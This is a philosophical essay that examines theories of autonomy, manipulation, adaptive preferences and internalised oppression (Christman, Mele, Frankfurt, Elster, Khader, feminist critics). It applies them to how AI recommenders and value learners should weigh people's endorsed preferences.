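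Mele also found a gap in the third condition, which requires the person to have been rational when the desire developed, or when she would have been reflecting on its development, but not now. Someone could take up long-distance running for good reasons and later become unable to think sensibly about it, even with a damaged heart, and her desire to run would still meet the condition. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require present rationality.

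In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman changed his test to whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in light of how it developed. A person who is alienated from a trait not only feels bad about it but also feels constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and wants to repudiate it and resist its effects. Christman gives the example of a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activity only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning its cause, her autonomy is in question.

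This version handles both the piano lessons and the reading lessons because it concerns the person's attitude to the trait given its history, not just her attitude to the history. Christman says he might consider his upbringing too restrictive and still accept how he turned out. The test also requires less than Frankfurt's wholehearted identification, since someone can be ironic about her ambitions, or only half happy with them, without being alienated from them.

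But the new test has more trouble with Beth. If she learns what the dean did, she will judge it by the values he gave her. She might be angry with him and still be glad of the result, much as the pianist is glad to be able to play. Christman tries to block such cases by excluding reflection influenced by factors that guarantee a particular verdict. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limits her opportunities to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. Beth's new values plausibly guarantee that she will approve of them, so this requirement may exclude her reflection too.

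The example of education raises the earlier difficulty again, because any thorough upbringing makes some verdicts much more likely than others. The neighbours could say that their son had every opportunity to raise the questions worth raising, and Christman would need a view about which questions those are. He does at least say that he favours letting people question what they have learned.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes a fuller statement from Christman's 2009 book. It applies to a person's basic organising values and commitments. It requires that she be competent to act on them, that she be able to reflect on them critically, and that sustained reflection in light of their history, under a variety of conditions, would not alienate her from them. She would be alienated from a value if she felt and judged that it could not be part of an acceptable story of her life. Beth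 might find such a story hard to tell because her life changed so abruptly, though religious converts often do it.

Quante objects that Christman shifts between alienation and deep alienation. If even mild alienation rules out autonomy, the test requires nearly as much as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to replace. If only deep alienation does, the test is too weak, because it excludes little more than people who can no longer present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. This problem would soon arise for a recommender. Suppose that Mara winces when she hears about the bookseller's campaign but still wants to read. Christman's definition suggests that wincing is not enough, but it does not specify how much more is needed.

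### Mele's test, and the trouble with bypassing

Mele's approach depends on how the influence reached the victim, not on her verdict about it. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, defines bypassing as a process that gets round a person's capacities for control over her mental life, such as her capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain her values. Ann developed her values at least partly by using such capacities, but Beth did not develop her new ones that way, and it makes no difference that she now likes them.

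De Marco explains why philosophers who write about bypassing reject the claim that a person acts unfreely whenever her action comes from an attitude she acquired through bypassing that she neither arranged nor consented to. A spike in blood sugar or bad digestion can influence a decision without engaging anyone's judgement. If that were enough to make an action unfree, people would do very little freely.

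The usual fix is to add conditions. Mele and others require that the change be significant. Michael McKenna adds that the person must be unable to remove or weaken the new attitude before she acts on it, and must have had no opportunity to assess it with abilities she already had. John Martin Fischer asks whether she had a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter it through her character and practical reasoning.

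Mele's own latest condition is much narrower. Under it, a person does not act freely if four things are true. First, for years his values prevented him from even wanting to do this kind of thing. Second, he was morally responsible for having those values. Third, very recent bypassing, to which he did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them so that the action now attracts him. Fourth, because of this transformation, he either cannot do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther reportedly said he could do no other, or any ability he has to do otherwise depends on values that the bypassing also produced.

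Mele designed this condition to explain only extreme cases of manipulation. It would not apply to the bookseller's campaign, which lasted a month and gave Mara a wish she could easily have had anyway. It also would not apply to the neighbours' son, who had no earlier system of values for his parents to overturn. Even the basic idea of bypassing is hard to apply to him, because a two-year-old can hardly assess a value critically, so his parents could not have engaged that capacity if they had tried. Much of early education builds the capacities that manipulators later bypass, and a test for bypassing gives little guidance on how to build them.

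It does suggest how people might recover from manipulation. De Marco describes another of Mele's cases, about a selfish father named Paul. While Paul sleeps, scientists implant the values of a devoted father and erase the competing ones. He wakes up wanting to borrow money for his daughter's college fees, wonders why he no longer cares about the new car he wanted, and decides he must have grown tired of his selfish ways. He reflects carefully and embraces his new values wholeheartedly. But the implanted values guided the reflection, so it is hard to see how an hour of it could make them his own.

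Mele also considers Paul's case over a longer period. Suppose that Paul always cared most about being happy, and that the scientists who implanted his new values left this one alone. Over the next year, he finds that his relationship with his children makes him happier than anything else has. He can now support the implanted values with one that the scientists did not give him. De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith, in whom manipulators implant only a strong desire to punch her friend Jane. Judith can examine the desire with the rest of her mind intact, and she may well reject it. A person's later endorsement of a desire is therefore fairly good evidence that it is now hers if the influence changed only that desire, but much weaker evidence if it changed most of her values at once, unless her endorsement rests on something the influence did not change.

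### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt judges a person's freedom by her present desires, whatever their history. He accepted that someone else may therefore be responsible, "even morally responsible", for whether she has freedom of the will (Frankfurt 1971, quoted in Cyr 2018, *Carving a Life from Legacy*). If Beth wants her passion for philosophy to move her, and it does, Frankfurt can condemn what the dean did to her and still hold that the passion is now Beth's.

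In a nastier case from Mele, a different woman called Beth has worked for years to become kind, while a man called Chuck has worked just as hard to stop feeling guilty about cruelty. While Beth sleeps, psychologists replace her values with his. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. On reflection she decides that she has finally seen through morality, and she kills him without reservations. By Frankfurt's conditions she does so of her own free will, which many people find very hard to believe.

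Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they have when they first become an agent. If people can act freely at all, their first free actions must come from a character they did not choose. Cyr sees no relevant difference between a person in that position and someone whose character came from manipulators, and concludes that manipulated people can act freely too.

The claim that there is no relevant difference is the weakest part of this argument. A young person who acts from her first character has not lost an earlier one, whereas Beth spent years forming values that the psychologists then destroyed. Mele's condition captures this difference because it requires an earlier system of values for which the person was responsible. Frankfurt could answer that the destroyed values are no longer part of Beth and cannot affect what belongs to her now. The disagreement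 is then about whether a past self has any claim on the present one. Cases like Beth's don't settle this, because people's reactions to them depend on how they already answer the question.

In his later paper, Cyr accepts that history matters, but only to how responsible someone is. Luck reduces control, and Beth had bad luck in how she acquired her character. She is therefore responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be. Cyr says the same about a despicable man who does something good after a sudden religious conversion. Both Beth and the convert can become more responsible over time, as children do, by reviewing and reshaping the values they find they have.

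Cyr's degrees measure responsibility, and they do not show that a system should give Beth's new preferences only partial weight. A person can have a good claim to help with a preference for which she is hardly responsible. It would be odd for an assistant to remind the convert about church services only half as often as it reminds people who grew up in the church. It is also unclear what the system should serve instead, since Beth no longer has her old preference for a balanced life. If an assistant kept clearing her evenings, she would reasonably feel that someone was interfering with her again.

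### Four ways of becoming a reader

Suppose that Mara wants to read in the evenings and endorses wanting to. She could have come to this in several ways. A hypnotist she consulted about headaches may have secretly planted both the desire and her approval of it. The bookseller may have shamed her into it with a month of videos. Her parents' church may have taught her from infancy that reading is a duty and idle amusement a sin. Or a friend may have persuaded her with honest arguments over several dinners. In the table, "resistance" is Christman's 1991 test and "non-alienation" is his later one. The bypassing column uses the general idea of bypassing and also requires that the change be significant, because Mele's four-part condition would apply to none of these histories unless the hypnotist had radically transformed Mara's values.

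| How Mara came to endorse reading | Resistance | Non-alienation | Bypassing | Frankfurt's structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis | Fails if she would have stopped the session | Fails if she would disown the desire on learning of it; unclear if the hypnotist also fixed her verdict | Fails if the change is large and hard to undo | Passes |
| Advertising | Depends on whether she would have minded being shamed | Depends on how she would feel about reading once she knew who paid | Probably passes, because the change is small | Passes |
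| Religious upbringing | Unclear, because an infant can't attend to the process | Passes if she accepts how she turned out and was free to ask questions | Unclear, because she had few capacities to bypass | Passes |
| Persuasive friend | Passes if she knew what the friend was doing and let her | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Frankfurt's column has the same entry in every row because Mara ends up with the same attitudes in each history. A designer who followed Frankfurt would never have to distinguish education from manipulation. But the system would have no basis for rejecting a preference that the hypnotist instilled, or one that a recommender instilled more slowly.

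The friend passes every test as long as she is honest. If she makes up a story about how scrolling causes blindness, Mara will assess the story, find it alarming and decide to read instead. Her judgement is working from a false premise but has not been bypassed, so a test that checks only for bypassing may fail to rule out the lie. Christman's later test does better here, since Mara might well disown a resolution that she owed to a lie. She might also have come to love novels in the meantime, in which case she could reasonably keep the desire and end the friendship.

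The tests' results differ most for the advertising, which is also the influence a recommender is most likely to come across. Shame can bypass a person's judgement, but it can also make her notice something she already believed. The campaign passes the bypassing test because its effect was small. But a year of such campaigns on different subjects could change Mara a great deal, even if no single one had a large enough effect to fail the test.

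### What a learner would have to know

To apply Frankfurt's test, a learner needs to know only Mara's present attitudes, though even these are hard to establish. The other tests require information that a recommender does not normally collect.

To apply Christman's 1991 test, the learner would need to know how Mara's desire developed and what she was like at the time, so that it could predict whether she would have resisted. Nobody can check that prediction, because the earlier Mara can't be asked. His 2009 test is easier to check, since a system that knew the history could tell her about it and see whether she disowned the desire. But her reaction would depend on how the system described the history. She might shrug if she heard that a bookseller had paid for the videos, but be furious if she heard that the bookseller chose them because they made lonely people ashamed of themselves. Both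 accounts could be true. The 2009 conditions require an adequate description of the history, so someone has to decide what an adequate description includes.

The bypassing test requires different evidence. The learner would have to know how the influence worked psychologically, what Mara valued before and after it, and whether she could have shaken off its effects. Records from before the influence would be especially valuable because they could show whether her present endorsement is based on something she already cared about, as Paul's eventually is.

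Doctors already face a version of this problem when a patient's wishes seem out of character. Ahlin cites two other bioethicists' warning that it is often hard to explain fully why we have a desire, and harder still to find out whether the explanation is right. He therefore proposes to presume that a desire is authentic unless there is sufficient reason to believe that the person would disapprove of having it after informed and critical reflection. The signs he looks for are causes alien to the person and a departure from her established identity. He would judge a desire inauthentic only if it is seriously undesirable by prevailing standards and the person wishes to live by those standards. Even then, he holds, the judgement does not by itself justify overriding what the patient wants. Quante also thinks that we should treat people as autonomous until there is a specific challenge to their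 autonomy.

A recommender could adopt this presumption without knowing anyone's life story. It would serve what Mara endorses unless it found a sign of trouble, such as an abrupt change in what she cared about just after an intense campaign. With enough records, it might have noticed Beth, but it might also have flagged Cyr's convert, whose change was just as abrupt. It would probably miss the church that taught Mara to read, because that influence began years before she opened an account.

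## Preferences adapted to narrow options

The dean, the hypnotist and the bookseller all set out to change what somebody wanted, but circumstances can also change it without anyone intending it. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He no longer wants them, so by his own account he loses nothing by going without.

The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form or change in response to a narrow set of available options. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice if what they could get has already shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping him away from them. But a utilitarian, who on Elster's description judges outcomes by how well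 they satisfy people's wants, would see no harm in doing so. A value learner that serves people's preferences has the same problem.

### Sour grapes and character planning

Wanting many things one can't have creates a tension that is hard to live with. Elster thinks that in adaptation, something like a drive relieves this tension by changing what the person wants, through a causal process that happens "behind my back". People can also relieve it on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist, for example, may see that she is frustrated, understand why, and set about wanting less. In doing so, she acts on a second-order desire.

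Suppose a man fails to get a promotion he badly wanted. If he comes to feel that the top job wasn't worth having, his preference has adapted. If he decides to make good use of the free time his present job leaves him, he is planning his character. If he tells himself that his bosses are afraid of his talent, he has changed his view of the situation and may want the job as much as before.

The man may end up equally content whether he adapts or plans. Elster thinks adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could have. It also tends to make them belittle what they can't have, whereas planners try to see more good in what they have. But these are only tendencies, and in general we have to look at how the preference formed. Elster later became less confident about planning as well, and in the *Preface and acknowledgements* to his book on the subject, he admits he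 was too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character.

The history of a preference is usually unavailable, so Elster looked for evidence in people's options. If someone wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows she is also free not to, then her desire is not a case of sour grapes, because a lack of alternatives did not produce it. Mara's desire to scroll passes this test because she could close the app whenever she liked, though it may still be a compulsion.

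His other test compares a person's rankings under two sets of options. Write $x \succ_1 y$ if she strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ when the first set is open to her, and $x \succ_2 y$ if she does so when the second set is. Elster suggests, "quite tentatively", that her preferences are autonomous only if

$$\text{there are no } x, y \text{ such that } x \succ_1 y \text{ and } y \succ_2 x$$

This allows a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference, but not a preference to reverse. In Elster's example, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than be free, and being a prisoner comes last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with a truly Stoic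 mastery of himself.

A preference can also change because someone has learned more about the options. A farm labourer who dreads moving to the city may find that he loves it. If he loves it because he has learned what city life is like, sending him back to the farm will not by itself make him prefer farming again, but it probably will if he has merely got used to the city. Elster therefore treats reversibility as the main, though imperfect, sign that a preference is adaptive.

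### Contentment among deprived people

In a passage that Gabriel quotes, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen observes that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone who grew up in better circumstances. Sen often cited a survey from 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, in which far fewer widows than widowers reported poor health, though he did not think the widows were healthier. He concluded that neither contentment nor the satisfaction of preferences is a good measure of how someone's life is going, and that we should look instead at her capabilities, meaning what she is able to do and be.

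The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman named Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband and regarded the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. She also describes malnourished women in rural India who apparently felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concludes that existing preferences can't be the foundation of a society's basic principles. She instead defends a list of central capabilities, such as bodily integrity and being able to play, that governments should secure for everyone. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion. Nussbaum still gives people's informed desires a supporting role, so she doesn't conclude that deprived people's wishes can be ignored.

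A designer who followed Sen or Nussbaum would serve people's interests rather than the preferences they endorse. Elster's objection to preference satisfaction, by contrast, concerns autonomy more than welfare. He imagines that people before the Industrial Revolution were satisfied with what they had. Industrialisation made them richer but also led them to want more than they could get, so they became less satisfied, though by then none of them would have gone back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that they should have stayed as they were. One who looks only at how people rank the two societies gets opposite answers before and after the change. Elster thinks the gain in autonomy can outweigh the loss in satisfaction, since we would not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, or by having people "tranquillise themselves" through adaptation.

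This argument works only if the new wants are more autonomous than the old ones. Elster accepts that the pursuit of more goods eventually becomes an addiction, though he denies that this happened early in industrialisation. He also admits he has no definition of an autonomous want.

### Colburn on hidden explanations

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. In the book that followed his essay, Elster treats autonomous desires as those left after we remove the products of certain suspect mechanisms. He therefore has no way to say what makes a mechanism suspect.

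Colburn also doubts that Elster can separate adaptation from character planning. Both are causal processes. Adaptation is unconscious, but so are the processes that make people hungry or sleepy, and those don't threaten autonomy. Planners act on second-order desires, but these may also be adaptations. For example, a woman who lives where independent-minded women have few options may come to wish that she had only obedient desires. If a value learner treated her endorsement as decisive, it would help her suppress whatever disobedient desires she had left.

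Colburn holds that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself when she would judge her ends valuable if she reflected on them, and when nothing undermines the independence of that reflection. Covert influence is one thing that undermines it. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while she is unaware of the explanation.

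He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval, people in the audience want ice cream and suppose they want it because it is nice. If one of them finds out about the advertisements, she may discover other reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see her desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, she no longer sincerely holds a preference that the advertisements alone explain. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. A character planner, by contrast, knows from the start why she is changing her desires.

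An AI system could test for covert influence by explaining to a person how their preference formed and checking whether they still hold it. Christman's later test is similar, but it checks whether the person feels alienated from the preference. The system would first have to find the right explanation, and people are understandably quick to reject unflattering ones.

Colburn's condition does not cover people who knowingly adapt their preferences. He mentions a woman who is always very hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. Her adaptation is not covert, and her preference may well be autonomous, though Colburn says in a note that there may still be something wrong with her situation. An assistant that ordered cheap food for her would be right about what she wanted, but she would also be better off with more money, and Sen's approach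 is designed to bring out facts of that sort.

### When adaptation is reasonable

A woman who preferred dancing to chess at thirty may prefer chess at seventy-five, when she can no longer dance because of her knees. Her ranking has reversed along with her options, so it violates Elster's condition. Elster could reply that she has learned to appreciate chess, but she might admit that she would go back to dancing if she had new knees. An assistant would still be silly to treat her love of chess as suspect. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues against Elster that people can adjust their desires to what is possible without becoming less autonomous or rational.

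A natural way to defend her preference is to rely on her own judgement of it. On this view, if she considers how she came to love chess and is glad that she does, the preference is rational and worth pursuing, whatever role her knees played. Second-order endorsement is then the test of which adaptations are acceptable. This test also avoids rejecting most of what people want, since nearly everyone's tastes were shaped partly by what was available.

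It is hard to say how much reflection the appraisal requires. People can endorse irrational preferences after thinking about them briefly, but hardly anyone could be fully informed about every alternative. This problem matters little for the chess player, who remembers dancing and knows what she is missing, but a great deal for someone like Vasanti, who might be proud of her patience if she had never seen a marriage without violence. Elster proposes giving more weight to the preferences of people who have experienced both alternatives, which would explain why the chess player's endorsement counts for more.

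However, that proposal has an unwelcome result when applied to disability. A person who was born deaf and is content to be deaf has never experienced hearing, but most of the hearing people who are sure she would be better off hearing have never experienced deafness either. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) discusses Elizabeth Barnes's argument that Sen's and Nussbaum's approach will exclude the preferences of many physically disabled people as adaptive. An approach meant to promote inclusion would then discount what some of the people it is supposed to include say about their own lives. A value learner could easily make the same mistake if its designers assumed that only people who had lowered their expectations would be content with a disability.

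Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development work, thinks that treating adapted preferences as a failure of autonomy is the wrong approach. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, grants that this approach seems to offer a way to identify these preferences while respecting different moral outlooks, but finds deep problems with it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes the alternative she developed in a later book. For Khader, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and we believe she might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living in better conditions. This definition does not require the person to be irrational or unaware of what has happened to her.

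Khader wants outsiders to see people with such preferences as agents who choose reasonably among bad options. One of her examples is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband by refusing unprotected sex. The woman has decided to accept the risk because she would otherwise lose her income and physical security, not because she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself. Khader also criticises Sen and Nussbaum for implying that deprived people generally fail to want what is good for them. She thinks deprived people fail to want it only in some respects, and that outsiders can build on their other desires.

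The reviewer objects that if the woman's choice is reasonable, nothing is wrong with her preferences, and it is unclear why we should call them adaptive rather than say she chose under bad conditions. The reviewer also thinks that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about how to treat people. It may be wrong or useless to tell people to abandon the values they grew up with, but this doesn't show that they hold those values autonomously. This second objection seems right. Khader's arguments give good reason to limit what a system may do to people whose preferences look adapted, but they don't show that it should take those preferences as its target. Her definition also relies on an idea of flourishing, which she keeps vague and wants outsiders to fill in by deliberating with the people concerned. A designer who adopted it could no longer claim to select preferences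 without a view of what is good for people.

### Learning from a restricted menu

Asha, an invented user of a job-matching app, lives in a town where the electrical firms throw away applications from women. Everyone there knows this, but the app's designers don't. The app shows her a sewing job and an electrician's apprenticeship five times, and each time she applies for the sewing job.

Suppose the app gives sewing a score $u_S$ and electrical work a score $u_E$, and assumes that when both are open she will choose sewing with probability

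$$P(\text{sewing}) = \frac{e^{u_S}}{e^{u_S} + e^{u_E}}$$

It considers two hypotheses, which it starts out thinking equally likely. On one, sewing scores 2.2 points more than electrical work, so she would choose it nine times in ten. On the other, it scores 2.2 points less, and she would choose it one time in ten. If both jobs had really been open to her, five applications for sewing would favour the first hypothesis by

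$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^5 = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

The app therefore estimates that Asha prefers sewing by almost exactly 2.2 points, the strongest preference that its hypotheses allow. If the firms began to hire women, then after a year of seeing other women work as electricians, Asha would choose the apprenticeship nine times in ten. That corresponds to a preference of about 2.2 points for the apprenticeship, so the app estimated the strength of her preference correctly but assigned it to the wrong option.

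*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about what a person could have chosen. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts, and a robot wrongly assumes that she could also see a cheaper packet with more peanuts. The paper finds that such mistakes usually do harm, though some kinds do much more than others. In the most extreme case, the learner takes the person's choice to be the worst one for her true aims and updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

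If the app accounted for the fact that only the sewing job was really open, it would predict that she would apply for it under either hypothesis. The ratio would be 1, so her five applications would be no evidence of how she compares the two jobs. This is an improvement, but the app still needs information about what she wants, and the obvious next step is to ask her.

Asking would work well if Asha is making the best of things, because she would reply that she'd rather be an electrician but there's no point in applying. Khader warns against confusing such a person with someone who prefers her situation, and the app would have confused the two if it had looked only at her applications.

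But Asha may be more like the fox. She may answer that electrical work is dirty and dull, that she prefers sewing, and that she is glad to be someone who does. The app now has two new hypotheses to compare. Either her preference is settled and would survive a year with both jobs open, or it is adapted and would reverse. If she would give this answer with probability 0.9 under both hypotheses, the ratio is again 1, and the answer doesn't help to decide between them. Her answer is honest and accurate about her present attitudes, but the hypotheses differ over what those attitudes would become if her options changed. An app that treated her endorsement as decisive would return to its original estimate with more confidence.

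Even if the app saw her change her mind after the firms began to hire women, it couldn't be sure that her earlier preference had been an adaptation to narrow options, since she might have changed her mind because she learned what electricians do. Following Elster, it could check by closing the apprenticeships again to see whether she went back to preferring sewing, but nobody should run that experiment.

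Gabriel warns that a system that responds only to preferences, or to preferences and expressed intentions, could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". If a thousand women in the town make the same choices as Asha, the app may learn that women there prefer sewing and stop showing them apprenticeships. It would then continue the firms' discrimination after the firms had stopped, and someone could defend this by citing the women's own choices, and perhaps their sincere endorsements.

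The designers could reduce this risk by recording which options were really open to people and by not treating a choice as evidence against an option that was closed. They could also let people try things, for example through a week's paid trial with an electrician. Elster suggests a policy of experimentation that would let people learn about new alternatives without committing themselves. He hesitates to take this very far, because he thinks people who grew up alternating between town and country would make a better-informed choice between them but have less character of their own. A week's trial is unlikely to have that effect. However, it requires a firm that is willing to take Asha on, and the app can't provide one by estimating her preferences more accurately.

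## Social power over the standards people reflect with

Suppose that the electrical firms in Asha's town had always hired women. Asha might still turn down the apprenticeship, because she grew up believing that decent women don't do that kind of work. Both jobs would be open to her, so her preference would come from that belief rather than from narrow options. She would use the same belief to answer if someone asked whether she approved of preferring to sew. Some feminist philosophers conclude from cases like this that a preference can pass both the endorsement and procedural independence tests without deserving the weight they would give it.

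### The deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented the case they discuss most. A wife buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to another city so that he can take a more attractive job, and thinks her own friendships hardly matter in comparison. She doesn't expect concessions from him in return. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill (2012) finds something morally defective in such submission. But he also sees that if the wife sacrifices only her own interests, nobody seems to have a right to complain.

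In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett asks readers to assume that nobody is forcing a wife to accept an unequal marriage. Her husband does not threaten her, divorce would not ruin her, and she is not making the best of bad alternatives. Garnett admits that this is unrealistic, because most women who commit to unequal relationships probably do so because their alternatives are bad. But their problem is external, like that of someone who hands over her purse to avoid being stabbed. He wants to isolate internalised oppression, in which a person accepts her role for reasons that would remain if her options improved, such as a belief that it is her duty.

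He argues that the wife can satisfy every prominent theory of the true self. She may endorse her motives and be satisfied with them, as Frankfurt requires, and they may follow from her judgements about what is worth doing, as Watson requires. She may also have acquired her values through the same kind of upbringing as other people.

Suppose that an AI assistant is helping the household decide whether to move. The husband prefers moving by 3 points, and the wife's mother, who lives with them, prefers staying by 5. The wife says she wants whatever her husband wants, so the assistant gives her the same score as him, and moving wins by 6 points to 5. But she defers to him in Garnett's sense, treating his desires as weighty reasons to act, whatever they are desires for. If he changed his mind, so would she. Her 3 points are a copy of his, so an assistant that serves what she endorses in effect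 counts his preference twice. Without her points, staying wins by 5 to 3. The assistant can't correct for this by asking what she would want if he had no opinion, since she may not have a preference of that kind.

### Four premises

The argument against the two tests goes as follows.

1. A preference has authority if the person endorses it through procedurally independent reflection.
2. People reflect by using standards of worth that they learned from their society.
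3. Power can shape those standards so that people endorse their own subordination, although nobody deceives or coerces them as they reflect.
4. An endorsement of that kind lacks authority.

A preference has authority for a value learner if the system should learn it and act on it. Premise 2 explains how premise 3 could be true, and the deferential wife seems to be the kind of person premise 3 describes. Her preference for deferring has authority under premise 1 but not under premise 4. Anyone who accepts premises 3 and 4 must therefore reject premise 1 and conclude that the two tests are not sufficient, though they could still be necessary.

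A defender of the tests could answer that power over someone's standards already violates procedural independence. This would save premise 1, but she would again have to distinguish education from manipulation. If she rules out only teaching that leads people to accept subordination, she is judging the standards by their content, and her test no longer depends only on how the endorsement came about.

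### How power could shape the standards

Premise 2 is true of everyone, so it can't discredit anyone in particular. In *Barriers to Self-Rule*, Wald (2010) compares Bill, who values helping the poor because his parents taught him compassion, with Judy, who was raised to believe that wives should obey their husbands and still believes it. Few people doubt that Bill's value is his own. If something is wrong in Judy's case, it can't be merely that she learned her standard from other people.

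In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes offered an account of what might be wrong, distinguishing three dimensions of power. In the first, one side gets its way in an open dispute, as when a husband insists on moving and his wife gives in. In the second, one side keeps the dispute from arising, as when the wife doesn't bring up the move because she knows her husband won't discuss it. In the third, power shapes what people want and believe so that they have no grievance to raise. They accept their place because they can't imagine another, or because they think it is natural or ordained by God. Someone who looked for power only in arguments, or in their avoidance, would find none in the deferential wife's marriage.

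But a couple who simply agree would look the same. Lukes suggested watching what people do when the power over them weakens, but it may never weaken. He also defined power by reference to people's real interests, so he needed a view of what those interests are, and the two tests were supposed to spare designers from needing one. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott argued that subordinate people often only pretend to accept their position, and speak quite differently among themselves. An assistant shared by a husband and wife would be badly placed to hear what the subordinate spouse says in private. If Scott is right, the third dimension of power is less common than it seems, but premise 3 requires only that some cases exist.

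Frankfurt uses a person's second-order desires to determine which of her first-order desires are really hers. In *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986), Marilyn Friedman objected that socialisation may shape people's higher-order attitudes more than their first-order desires. This is plausible, because parents and churches can teach a girl what a good wife wants more easily than they can make her enjoy it. A woman may sincerely believe that her place is at home and still be miserable there, and her misery may be a better guide than her principles. Huck Finn was in a similar position, since the people around him had taught him that helping Jim was wrong.

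But society can shape feelings as well as principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who does very well in her courses and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Her shame and her considered opinion that looks matter come from the same standard, so Friedman's approach would detect no conflict between them.

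Benson used the student against Christman's 1991 test, which asks whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire if she had attended to it. He thinks the norms of beauty are so deeply ingrained in her that she would not have resisted. The student is a convincing case of what premise 3 describes if she picked up the standard from her mother and her friends, who believed it themselves and wished her well. If she got it from the fashion industry, one could object that the industry manipulated her and that she therefore fails the test of procedural independence.

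### The feminist intuition

Natalie Stoljar supports premise 4 with what she calls the feminist intuition, which Wald quotes as the claim that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous." Her main cases come from the sociologist Kristin Luker's research on women who risked pregnancy by not using contraception and later sought abortions. Some felt that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex, or that getting pregnant would prove their worth. Stoljar argues that women like these may have weighed the costs and benefits and met all the usual procedural conditions, so only the content of the norms can explain what is wrong.

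Wald points out that the intuition is too broad. It implies that a man who oppresses women because he has absorbed the same norms is also not autonomous, and Stoljar doesn't seem to want to excuse him. Wald therefore restricts the intuition to norms that oppress the person who holds them.

Stoljar assumes the intuition without arguing for it. This is a weakness, because many people who share her political aims don't share it. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, observes that feminists disagree about cases where a woman endorses the belief that wives should be submissive. Some judge that traditional lives can be autonomous, while others think any theory that allows this must be wrong.

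A better argument for premise 4 is that if people go on teaching a standard mainly because it benefits husbands, its popularity is no evidence that it is a good standard for wives. A woman who approves of her life because it meets that standard therefore has little reason to think her life is good for her. This seems right, but it shows only that her endorsement is poor evidence about her interests. People are usually entitled to make decisions about their own lives even when their reasons are bad. So the assistant might learn very little from her endorsement about whether moving would be good for her, and still have to go by it when deciding whether to book the removal van.

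### Accepting the wife's endorsement

Procedural accounts of autonomy judge a desire by how the person formed and reviewed it, not by what the desire is for. Their defenders mostly reject premise 4. They say that if the deferential wife has reflected in the right way, her endorsement has authority even though she endorses subordination.

Christman has a political reason for this view. He thinks a state is legitimate only if its citizens can endorse its principles, and that it must treat them as the fundamental representatives of their own values, even though most people know themselves rather badly. A theory that disqualified some endorsements because of their content would let officials set aside any citizen's view they disliked.

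Friedman, too, defends a procedural account in her later work, despite her earlier warning about second-order desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman accepts that reflection is less reliable under such conditions. But if the woman's beliefs express what she really cares about, her preference for staying reaches the threshold for autonomy, although she is less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. The same would presumably be true of the deferential wife. A system that followed Friedman would have to find out whether deferring is what the wife cares about most deeply, and her cheerfulness does not settle this.

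The encyclopedia also reports Uma Narayan's discussion of the Pirzadi women of a Sufi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value it as a sign of propriety and of higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating women like these as dupes. They recognize the disadvantages and think the benefits are worth it, and an outsider who discounted their endorsement would need to know something they don't.

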